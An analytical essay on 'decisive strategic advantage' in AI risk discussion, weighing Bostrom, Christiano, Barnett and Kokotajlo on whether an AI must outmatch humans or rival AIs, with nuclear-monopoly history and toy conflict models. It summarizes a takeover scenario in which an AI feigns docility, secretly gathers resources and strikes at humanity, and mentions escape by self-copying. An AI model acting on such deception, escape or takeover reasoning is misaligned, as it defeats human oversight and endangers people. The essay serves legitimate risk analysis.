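# Decisive strategic advantage: an advantage over other AI systems or over humans?

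## What is a decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over others large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The term is used in writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and its standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence*, about what may follow once machines greatly surpass people in intelligence, describes it as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination" (Bostrom, 2014). A company that dominates its market falls far short of this, and so does a country that would win most of the wars it might fight.

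The advantage also depends on its time and place. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough today. The holder can be a single AI, a group of AIs, a company or a state, provided that it acts on one plan. Katja Grace (2014) explains why in *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. All the copies of one AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity, but if they worked for different owners with different aims, no one would hold a decisive advantage, because no one would control their combined abilities.

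Bostrom is mainly interested in what such an advantage could lead to, which he calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a powerful AI that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. The term does not imply that the arrangement is good or bad.

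A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of the world against human wishes. A misaligned AI with a decisive strategic advantage could carry out a takeover, which is why the concept matters to people who work on AI safety.

### Takeoff and lead

Whether anyone could get so far ahead depends heavily on how fast AI improves after it reaches the human level. Bostrom calls this period of improvement the takeoff. It starts when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability and ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined abilities of present-day humanity. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These boundaries are loose (a chapter later he counts weeks as fast and "many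 years" as slow), and for most purposes it is enough to distinguish takeoffs of days to months from takeoffs of years or more.

The faster the takeoff, the more a lead over the next project matters. Suppose the front-runner is six months ahead. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the runner-up is only slightly less capable at any given moment, but if it lasts a week, the front-runner finishes its takeoff before anyone else begins.

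Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He sets out the reasoning as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply almost all of the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one.

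In Bostrom's illustration, outside effort stays constant at *c* and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's ability *I*. Ability then grows exponentially, at the rate *cI*, and Bostrom chooses *c* so that it doubles every 18 months. Once the system's own ability adds to the effort, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months ability has grown a thousandfold. These numbers depend on the assumption about recalcitrance, and Bostrom concedes that nobody yet knows the shape of that curve. If improvements became harder as fast as effort grew, the same equation would give steady growth and no explosion.

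### Having, using and keeping an advantage

Discussions of the subject often run together having a decisive advantage, using it, and keeping what it has won.

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to take control. Its holder may not have used it, and might not even know about it. Bostrom writes that "could" is different from "would", and he treats whether a decisive advantage would lead to a singleton as a separate question.

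An actor with a decisive strategic advantage can choose whether to use it, and that choice depends partly on how destructive using it would be. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. That nation would be far more tempted to strike first than one that had to fight a ruinous war for the same result. So the size of an advantage affects how likely an actor is to use it as well as how likely it is to succeed, although an AI may weigh such things quite differently from a government.

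Keeping control is harder to define, because "complete world domination" has no stated duration. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, since it may require safety from both present and future attacks. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom describes how a leader might achieve this safety by using its technology to stop others from catching up, above all in the fields on which its security depended. He adds that surveillance and mind-control technologies might let a singleton suppress internal challenges indefinitely. A power that could defeat everyone this year, but could not stop a rival from rearming in five years, would have a decisive strategic advantage only if domination does not have to last that long.

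### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

These judgements are hard even in hindsight, as the early history of the atomic bomb shows. The United States built the bomb in 1945 and was the only country with this weapon, the most destructive ever made, until the Soviet Union built its own about 49 months later.

The US nuclear stockpile stayed very small for most of the period from 1945 to 1949 and then grew quickly. The US Department of Energy (1993) lists 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, Gartner's table in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives higher counts of 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948, but shows the same pattern.

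Bostrom thinks that the United States may have had, or been able to achieve, a decisive military advantage in these years. He describes two ways it could have tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into a singleton. The violent way was to build up its arsenal at full speed, then threaten, and if necessary carry out, a first strike against the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, both favoured such a hard line. The peaceful way was to trade the monopoly for a strong international authority. The United States tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under the control of an international agency and required the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin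 refused because he could see that the Soviet bloc would be outvoted.

Some people still believe that the atomic bomb gave its owners mastery. Leopold Aschenbrenner relies on this belief in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares the arrival of superintelligence to the start of the atomic era and predicts that those who have superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those who don't.

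American officers at the time were less confident. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the likely effects of the current war plan, which called for attacks on 70 target areas in the Soviet Union, mainly with atomic bombs, over about 30 days. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths, a further 4 million casualties, and a temporary loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, with oil refining hit especially hard (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). It concluded that the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the people, and that most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight. It also expected that the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and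 the Far East, and would weaken only later as fuel and equipment ran short.

The committee generously assumed that every planned bomb would arrive on target. Its instructions left the chances of delivery to another study. According to the Department of Energy's figures, the whole 1948 stockpile also had too few bombs to drop one on each of the 70 areas. Lumifer, a commenter in Grace's reading group, argues that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that destroying a few more cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe.

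The report is not conclusive. Harmon and colleagues assessed a plan for a war that the Soviet Union had started, using the weapons available in 1949. They also judged that the bomb would be a major element of Allied strength, with "transcending" advantages from its early use, and the Joint Chiefs regarded the predictions about Soviet morale as only informed opinion. Nobody asked the committee what a crash programme of bomb-building from 1945 onwards, aimed at preventing a Soviet bomb, might have achieved. Bostrom's violent route begins with such a programme. The doubters therefore have the better case about the arsenal that the United States actually had, but the evidence does not settle the matter for the one it might have built.

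The United States never used its monopoly in the way Russell and von Neumann had in mind. Bostrom calls the human, moral, economic and political costs of attempting world conquest by nuclear war "almost unthinkably large", even for a country that faced no nuclear retaliation. The monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 1949, which the United States did not prevent. Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world in this way, it was already a large part of that world, and a small group within the bomb project would have found it very hard to do the same.

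### Rival projects or humanity?

Much of the dispute about the American nuclear monopoly is about what the Soviet Union could still do in response, given its army, its factories and its distance from American bases. In that case, at least everyone knew who the opponent was. With AI it is less clear who the opponent would be, and Bostrom's book gives different answers in different places.

In Chapter 5, which contains the definition, Bostrom asks whether "one machine intelligence project" will get so far ahead of the competition that it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The answer depends on how far the front-runner leads its followers and how fast ideas spread between them. A winning project would use its lead to disable the competing projects and establish a singleton. Its opponents here are mainly other developers and their machines.

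In Chapter 6, Bostrom instead supposes a superintelligent machine that wants to seize power in a world where "it has as yet no peers". Researchers build an AI that can improve itself. It becomes better at AI design than they are, and its abilities grow rapidly. It hides them and pretends to be docile while it secretly gathers money, computing power and human helpers. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps with a strike that eliminates humanity and any automatic systems people have built that could resist intelligently. Its makers are now among its opponents, and it has no rival of similar ability.

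Not everyone agrees that such a machine would win even that contest. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), from the same reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares people facing a superintelligence to mice facing a man. Davis asks whether a better comparison might be mice facing an elephant, which has a much bigger brain than mice but lacks a man's mastery over them.

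Chapter 6 also sets a stricter standard for some abilities than its takeover scenario requires. In hacking, strategy and social manipulation, Bostrom credits an AI with a "superpower" if its skill is high compared with that of other agents, such as rivals or computer security experts. In technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification, the AI's ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of global civilization combined. This second standard counts rival AIs as well as people, so at most one agent at a time can meet it in a given field. It also assumes that the abilities of these people and AIs can be added together.

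The two chapters are consistent if the takeoff is fast. A project that finishes its takeoff before any other has started has beaten its rivals, and the only opposition left is humanity with much weaker machines. This no longer holds in a slow takeoff, where several AIs might each be able to overpower people who had no comparable AI to help them, but not be able to overpower one another. Each AI would then have a decisive strategic advantage if measured against unaided humans, but not if measured against rival AIs.

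An estimate of takeover risk can therefore depend on whether the opponent is other AIs or humanity, even if the facts about the AIs stay the same. The choice of opponent also affects how people should respond to the risk, because narrowing the gap between AI developers protects humanity only if the other AIs would hinder a takeover.

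## Whom must the holder be able to beat?

The claim that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage leaves four things unspecified: who holds the advantage, who opposes the holder, what the opposition has at that date, and what counts as winning. Most of the confusion is about the opposition, but the holder and the goal need to be specified first because they determine who would have a reason to resist.

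### The holder and the goal

A holder must be a strategic unit, meaning a set of people or AIs that acts on one plan. The copies of a very capable AI may not form such a unit, for example if its developer sells versions adapted to each buyer's goals. Katja Grace calls such divided control the usual outcome for a new technology.

A shared plan, rather than shared code, makes AI systems a single holder, so two quite different models that had agreed on a joint plan would count as one. A shared plan matters just as much for groups of people. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the usual arguments about AI takeover, points out that one can trivially pick out a set of people who control more than 99% of the world's wealth and resources. These people could in principle take over the world if they united to do so, but they don't, largely because they do not act as a group.

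At the other extreme, a holder can include so many people that hardly anyone is left for it to dominate, and the claim that it has a decisive advantage becomes empty. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considers whether the entire world economy might count as a project with a decisive advantage today. He answers "maybe", but finds the description strained because almost everyone is part of the economy.

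Winning can mean domination, destruction or escape. Domination is the standard meaning. Destruction is a lower bar, because an attacker that wiped out civilisation would cause a catastrophe even if it perished in the attack and never ruled anything. Some writers call a position strong enough to threaten catastrophe, but not to rule, a major strategic advantage. Escape from control is usually a lower bar still, because an AI that has copied itself to computers its makers cannot find has to outwit only the people looking for it.

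Even domination can be read more or less strictly. SteveG, a commenter in Grace's reading group, argued that a ruling AI could hardly ensure it was the only one, since another might survive unobtrusively in some niche for tens of thousands of years. Sebastian Hagen replied that it would not need to be the only one, because it could let other intelligences exist as long as it monitored them and limited how much power they could acquire. Hagen's reading fits Bostrom's singleton better, because a singleton may leave others largely alone. On that reading, the holder must be able to stop its opponents but need not eliminate them.

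*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series on how an actor might gain such an advantage, proposes a more practical test. An actor passes if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to improve its technology. Such an actor would eventually dominate the world, even in a slow takeoff, and might never have to fight a war.

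Because the test includes political will, the same weapon can give a decisive advantage to one actor but not to another. The essay's example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a select few, which a terrorist group might find acceptable but a democracy would not. The test is useful for judging which threats to take seriously, but less useful for comparing strength, because it doesn't separate what an actor could do from what it would do, a distinction Bostrom has good reason to make.

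### Four possible oppositions

In discussions of AI takeover, the opponent is usually one of four: humans without advanced AI, humans with AI that obeys them, rival AI systems, or everyone else combined.

In Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine with no peers, that machine, or several acting together, must beat humans who have ordinary computers, weapons and institutions but no advanced AI. For many readers, this is the comparison that matters. Liso, another commenter in the reading group, wrote that we fear an AI's advantage over humans, not over ants, and that an AI that only replaced us in our niche might mean nothing to the rest of life on Earth.

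Humans are harder to beat if they have AI that obeys them. They would be much better placed against a hostile AI if other AIs already guarded their networks, ran their factories and advised their generals. But these AIs would help only if they did what people wanted during the takeover attempt, and their behaviour on ordinary days may be a poor guide to whether they would.

In a race between developers, the holder must be able to beat rival AI systems. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, argues that superintelligence is not in itself a decisive advantage, because AIs that are only slightly less capable may be able to resist. Wu thinks the rivals have the easier task, because countering the front-runner usually takes less time than learning to dominate everyone. Even a front-runner that could break into a rival's system would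 need time to take full control of it, and the rival could use that time to find a defence. Wu offers little evidence that countering is generally quicker, and nuclear missiles, for example, are much easier to build than to stop.

A project could disable every competing AI and still be vulnerable to people. It might depend on engineers who could turn it off, or on a government that could seize its data centres.

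Read strictly, "complete world domination" requires an advantage over everyone else combined, meaning all the people, all their AIs and all the rival AIs on one side. A holder that some party could still stop does not dominate the world, however easily it would defeat the rest. Kokotajlo gives the example that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. Each had a decisive advantage over the people who lived there, but not over the world as a whole.

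Beating humans is therefore enough only if the other AIs do not resist. They might stay out of the fight, join the attacker, or find out too late. Whether they resist depends on their motives and what they know, so even a perfect measurement of the front-runner's abilities would not show that it had to beat only humans.

How demanding the strict comparison is depends partly on what one measures. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, measures productivity. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Diego Caleiro, a commenter, objected that a project need not capture half of the world economy, because controlling a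 small, well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be more than enough. Caleiro is right that force matters more than output in a short conflict. In a long one, the armies would draw on the economies behind them, and Christiano's comparison would become the relevant one.

The rest of the world may also fail to unite against the holder. Joshua Fox, in the same discussion, cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that disease had helped the Spanish and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have similar help. It might advise one side on strategy in a world war between human factions, and somehow be in charge when the war ended. The Spanish never had to defeat everyone in Mexico or Peru at once, so their success is better evidence of how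 poorly opponents can unite than of Spanish strength.

### Why the bar rises

The ability an AI needs also depends on when it acts. Barnett argues that the ability needed to take over the world increases with the general level of technology. He says that inventing a gun does not make you very powerful if other people can have guns too, and that being very smart does not give you overwhelming power in a world full of very smart agents. The same reasoning underlies the EA Forum's point about a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000, and Kokotajlo's guess that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, though it lost to the world of its own time.

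Barnett uses the argument against the fear that small groups of ordinary citizens will build an AI able to disempower humanity. He replies that by the time they can build very capable systems, large companies and governments will have filled the world with them. Either humans will have lost control already, or a takeover will be much harder, because many AIs will have a stake in preventing it.

The argument works only if other people have guns too. Wu notes that muskets and advanced ships helped Europeans easily conquer peoples who had no guns. The bar therefore rises only as fast as new technology reaches the opposition and works for it. AI systems that people own but cannot control do not raise the bar. They would lower it if a hostile AI could take command of them, because people who had handed their defences over to such systems would lose those defences.

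*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) makes Bostrom's definition more specific by saying that a decisive strategic advantage means having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. Whether an agent has the advantage therefore depends on what its opponents can do. If they acquire a new weapon, an ally or an AI of their own, the agent must also be able to counter the new moves this gives them. An agent that can counter everything humans and rival AIs might do together can also counter everything humans might do alone, but an advantage over humans does not establish an advantage over everyone.

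Takahashi also explains why a slight edge over other agents is not enough. To stay ahead of its rivals, an agent must predict their actions and the consequences before they can respond. For many problems, the computation required grows very steeply with the number of variables, so extra computing power brings only a logarithmic benefit. For example, if looking one step further ahead doubles the work, a thousand times as much computing power allows only about ten more steps. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to be sure that none could outsmart it. It would also have to predict disturbances from the environment.

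"All possible moves" is a very strict standard, because read literally, an AI that would win 99 times out of 100 would not have a decisive advantage. In practice people seem to mean something weaker, a very high chance of success, which a simple model can represent.

### An illustration

Suppose that humans have a strength of 1, an AI called A has a strength of 10, and another AI called B has a strength of 6. These numbers are arbitrary and serve only as an illustration. Suppose also that allies add their strengths together and that each side's chance of winning is its share of the total:

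Chance of winning = own side's strength ÷ total strength of both sides

Against humans alone, A wins with a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If B joins the humans, A's chance drops to 10/17, or 59%. If B joins A instead, the two AIs beat the humans with a probability of 16/17, or 94%.

B's help would raise A's chance of beating the humans by 3 percentage points, while its opposition would lower that chance by 32, so B matters far more to A as an enemy than as an ally. These figures don't predict which side B would choose, but *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three historical systems of three great powers, finds that the two weaker powers strongly tend to ally against the strongest. Even if A lost, humans might not be left in control, because B would still be six times as strong as they are.

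A does not improve its chance of ruling the world by fighting the humans first. Suppose B stands aside while A fights the humans, and A, if it wins, takes over their strength and fights B with 11 against 6. A wins the first war with a probability of 10/11 and the second with a probability of 11/17, so its chance of winning both is 10/17, the same as against humans and B together. The order does matter to the humans, who lose 91% of the time when A fights them first.

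The model also shows how much A's chance depends on whether the humans' own AI obeys them. Suppose B is absent and the humans have an AI with a strength of 4. If it fights for them, A's chance is 10/15, or 67%. If it does nothing, A's chance is 91%, as before, and if it joins A, the chance rises to 14/15, or 93%. An inventory of the humans' AI systems would not distinguish these three cases.

Barnett's rising bar appears here too. To have a 91% chance, A must be ten times as strong as its opposition, which requires a strength of 10 against humans alone, 50 against humans with their obedient AI, and 70 against humans and B. A would lose much of its advantage if it stayed at 10 while humans acquired the obedient AI.

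The figure of 91% is familiar from chess. Chess organisations rank players by Elo ratings, named after the chess master Arpad Elo, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If *D* is the number of points by which one player leads another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

An Elo gap of 0 points gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 200 gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a tenfold advantage in the share model equals a 400-point Elo gap. On this scale, A is 400 points ahead of humans alone but only about 62 points ahead of humans and B together. Kokotajlo uses Elo ratings in this way to compare states' ability to wage war.

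A chess player with a 400-point rating lead is expected to score about 91%, which still means dropping about one point in every eleven games. That margin is comfortable in a tournament, but an AI that tried to seize the world and failed might not be able to try again.

### What the model leaves out

The exact percentages depend on the rule that turns strength into a chance of winning, and economists who study conflict use more than one. Some raise each side's strength to a power before calculating its share of the total, which makes superiority count for more. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that success may instead depend on the difference between the two sides' resources. The table applies three rules to the same numbers. The difference rule has an adjustable constant, set here so that A again has a 91% chance against humans alone.

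| Contest | Share of strength | Share of squared strength | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against humans | 91% | 99% | 91% |
| A against humans and B | 59% | 67% | 68% |
| A and B against humans | 94% | 99.6% | 98% |

B's resistance lowers A's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points under all three rules. It would matter much less in a conflict where even a small superiority was nearly always enough to win. With the strengths raised to the tenth power, for example, A would beat humans and B together 97% of the time. Someone who expects AI conflict to be that one-sided can accept that other AIs would resist and still think the front-runner would win.

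Surprise, which the model ignores, can make a conflict that one-sided. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret, such as a drone swarm that an AI company has hidden from the state. If A can win before B and the humans realise that they are under attack, they never get to use their combined strength of 7. But secrecy can also hurt the front-runner, because a plan that depends on it may fail as soon as someone finds out and because, as Wu notes, the front-runner may not know about rivals that are developing in secret.

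The model also treats attack and defence as the same thing. If attacking is much easier than defending, B might be able to do A great damage but be unable to protect anyone from A. Adding B to the human side would then help humans deter an attack but not block one. Nuclear powers already rely on this kind of deterrence. Under mutually assured destruction, each side expects the other to survive a first strike and retaliate with unacceptable damage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that a decisive advantage must include a way to defeat this threat, such as destroying the other side's missiles, killing the leaders who would order the launch, or protecting its holder's own population. Deterrence also works only if the holder cares about what it would lose, and an AI might not care about losing cities.

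Finally, allies may coordinate badly. The combined strength of 7 assumes that humans, with 1, and B, with 6, fight as one. If B held back half of its strength out of mistrust, the opposition would have a strength of 4, and A's chance would rise from 59% to 71%. But mistrust need not have this effect. In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler model rivals who join forces against a common threat. They find that the rivalry makes the allies commit more resources in advance and leave less of the fighting to each other. This improves their chance of winning, but the weaker ally, which would be humanity in an alliance with B, has to commit a larger share of what it has.

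## Can one AI get far enough ahead of the others?

If rival AIs would resist a takeover, the leading AI has to get far enough ahead of them as well as humanity. Whether it can do so depends on how large a lead it needs and how large a lead it is likely to get. People have argued about both for more than a decade.

### A small lead in an accelerating takeoff

Bostrom starts from past technological races. In Grace's summary of his examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Even if the next project began its takeoff before the leader had finished, Bostrom thinks the leader might win, because an accelerating takeoff turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability.

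His own growth equation, in which ability doubles every 18 months before the crossover and then grows a thousandfold in about the same time, shows how large. Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path, but starts a little later. Taking the leader's ability at the crossover as 1, the equation gives these results:

| Rival's delay | Rival's ability when the leader is at 1 | Rival's ability when the leader is at 1,000 |
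|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.96 | 25 |
| 3 months | 0.89 | 8 |
| 6 months | 0.79 | 4 |

A rival three months behind is 11% less capable than the leader at the crossover and more than 99% less capable at the end. But the rival will also reach 1,000 three months after the leader does, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If ability kept doubling every 18 months, the same rival would stay 11% behind forever.

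The equation leaves out anything the rival might learn from the leader. Bostrom thinks even a rival that could watch the leader closely would lose months switching to the leader's approach. Larks, a commenter in Grace's reading group, doubted this, since anyone with access to the leader's code could just run it. Daniel Filan replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. Bostrom also expects an AI to keep secrets better than a human organisation, because its parts have no interests of their own and so no reason to defect.

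Wu raises two doubts. First, progress might be exponential early on and logarithmic later, in which case the leader would slow down at a bottleneck while the others caught up. Second, it takes time to turn a breakthrough into power, and competitors can build on the same science in the meantime. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody exploded an atomic bomb until July 1945. A superintelligence would presumably need less time than the physicists of the 1940s, but it would still have to build or seize something in the physical world, and three months is not long for that.

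It is also unclear where the first lead would come from. Grace says that a large gap needs either a sudden jump in one project's ability or a period in which that project improves consistently faster than the others. It isn't obvious that either would happen before the crossover, when most of the improvement comes from the outside world and rivals are probably improving at a similar rate. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research for nine years and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He found that the success of most big systems depended on getting many details right. This is evidence against sudden jumps, but it is dated, since Hanson had left the field some twenty years before he wrote this.

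### How much a small project would have to grow

Christiano begins his 2014 reply to Bostrom by arguing that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, through one country or coalition. A small group with a technological edge does research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless the edge is big enough to make up for the group's size. The group also has a good reason to sell or lease its inventions, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. In a war, selling may strengthen an enemy, but Christiano expects allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage from AI therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual.

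His estimate that a billion-dollar team would need to become about 10,000 times as productive follows from the size of the world economy. World output in 2014 was roughly $80 trillion, or 80,000 times the team's budget. A 10,000-fold gain would make the team as productive as an ordinary organisation with a budget of $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would bring it to only $1 trillion, less than the roughly $1.8 trillion a year that governments were then spending on their armed forces.

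The larger a project's budget, the smaller the productivity gain it needs. A project that spent $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano's figure is therefore a strong argument against a decisive advantage for a small laboratory, but a weaker one against a decisive advantage for a developer that already controls a noticeable share of the world's resources.

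Christiano says a sudden change in what counts as valuable could get around the arithmetic. If AI research went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. The change would have to be fast and foreseen by few people, since investors who expected it would already have bid up the price of such companies. He considers this unlikely, and thinks clearer communication about AI could make it even less likely. He also expects that governments would confiscate a dominant company's assets long before the company began taking theirs.

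Barnett comes to a similar conclusion from how power is distributed now. He suggests looking at wealth among individuals, revenue among businesses and power among nations. All three are very unequal, roughly following a Pareto distribution, in which a few members hold most of the total. Yet a single member rarely holds more than 80%. Barnett infers that we should expect the same of AI agents unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.

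His argument allows a lot of inequality. Suppose there are ten agents, and the second has half as much power as the first, the third has one-third as much, and so on. The leader then has 34% of the total. If power instead falls off with the square of an agent's rank, so that the second has a quarter as much as the first and the third has a ninth, the leader has 65%, which is still below 80%.

The weak point of Barnett's argument is its choice of comparisons. One of his readers asked why he had left out the distribution of power among biological species, where humans are far ahead of all the others. Barnett's examples are individuals, companies and nations, which all rely on human abilities, and those differ much less from person to person than between humans and chimpanzees. His comparisons are a reasonable guide if rival AIs are about as different as rival companies, but not if one of them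 might be as far ahead of the next as we are of other apes. His argument therefore works better as a default for a slow takeoff and cannot rule out Bostrom's fast takeoff, because a fast takeoff would produce such differences.

### A leader that keeps its discoveries secret

Kokotajlo argues that a decisive advantage is possible even in a gradual takeoff. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he argues, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI will be able to take over the world.

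He first claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, he says, the newer planes would be limited only by their ammunition. If a 30-year lead was enough then, the equivalent lead is 3 years when progress is ten times as fast, and about three and a half months when it is a hundred times as fast.

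Commenters on Kokotajlo's post questioned the 30-year figure. One argued that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because Europe could not yet supply enough, and that good steel would also have been scarce. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe first and then rebuilt its industry there. The same commenter pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States fought opponents whose serious weapons mostly dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s, and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo's examples of ships and planes are good evidence that a 30-year lead wins battles, but they are little evidence that it lets the winner rule conquered territory, which is harder.

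Another commenter objected that the figure comes from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world. A project with a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and ruled the region three years later. But Cortés had the backing of Spain and many local allies, so his own share of the region's income is a poor measure of the force on his side.

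In his second step, Kokotajlo explains how a project could get 0.3 to 3 years ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. He imagines projects that each produce innovations at their own rate. Each project can publish an innovation or hoard it, and can use everything public as well as its own hoard. So the project with the largest hoard has the most innovations to use, even if the others together discover far more.

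Suppose the world produces 100 innovations a year. The leading project makes 12 of them, five rivals make 8 each, and all six keep their innovations secret. Everyone else makes the remaining 48 and publishes them. After five years, there are 240 public innovations. Including its own, the leader can use 300, and each rival can use 280. The leader has made only 12% of the world's innovations but can use more than anyone else, and its margin over each rival grows by 4 a year. If having more innovations also speeds up further discovery, as it would in an intelligence explosion, the margin grows faster.

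The model assumes that the leader keeps its secrets, can survive without revealing them through its products, and faces rivals that do not share their secrets with each other.

Kokotajlo expects technology to speed up 10 to 100 times while leaks and successful spying increase only a little, because the same kinds of people and institutions would still be involved. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its atomic bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is much leakier than one company. Kokotajlo later told Rodriguez in an interview that, according to security experts at major AI labs, the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated the labs already, which counts against this part of the argument. A spy who copied a finished AI model would also get all the innovations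 in it at once, but would still need enough computers to run it.

As for money, Kokotajlo notes that AI companies often go years without a profit. At the time, DeepMind was losing Google's parent company about a billion dollars a year. Christiano replied that a company that sells its technology can put the income into more research, and so will usually outgrow one that hoards it. This would matter even more in an economy growing as fast as the scenario assumes, because backers rich enough to fund the leader one year might be poor by comparison three years later. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a hoarder could sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Many leading AI developers now do this by charging people to use their models over the internet while keeping the models on their own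 or rented computers.

The rivals could also combine. In the example above, five rivals that shared their hoarded innovations would have 440 to the leader's 300. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and hard to keep secure, because the more members it has, the more of its discoveries will reach the leader. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength to form. That prediction supports his critics' case more than his own, since no coalition would then have a decisive advantage over the others. He also points out, correctly, that a successful coalition is itself a kind of project and might gain the decisive advantage, but its members would have to agree on what to do with it.

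### Kokotajlo's correction

About a year and a half later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew the central argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time.

In the example, each rival is 20 innovations behind the leader after five years but gains access to 56 new ones a year, so it will match the leader's current total in a little over four months. If everyone suddenly became ten times as fast, the rival would need only 13 days. The leader would have to hoard ten times as many innovations to stay more than four months ahead.

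Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars accelerating down the same slip road, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the distance between the cars grows, but the second is still three seconds behind when both reach the motorway. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot. He concludes that keeping a 3-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

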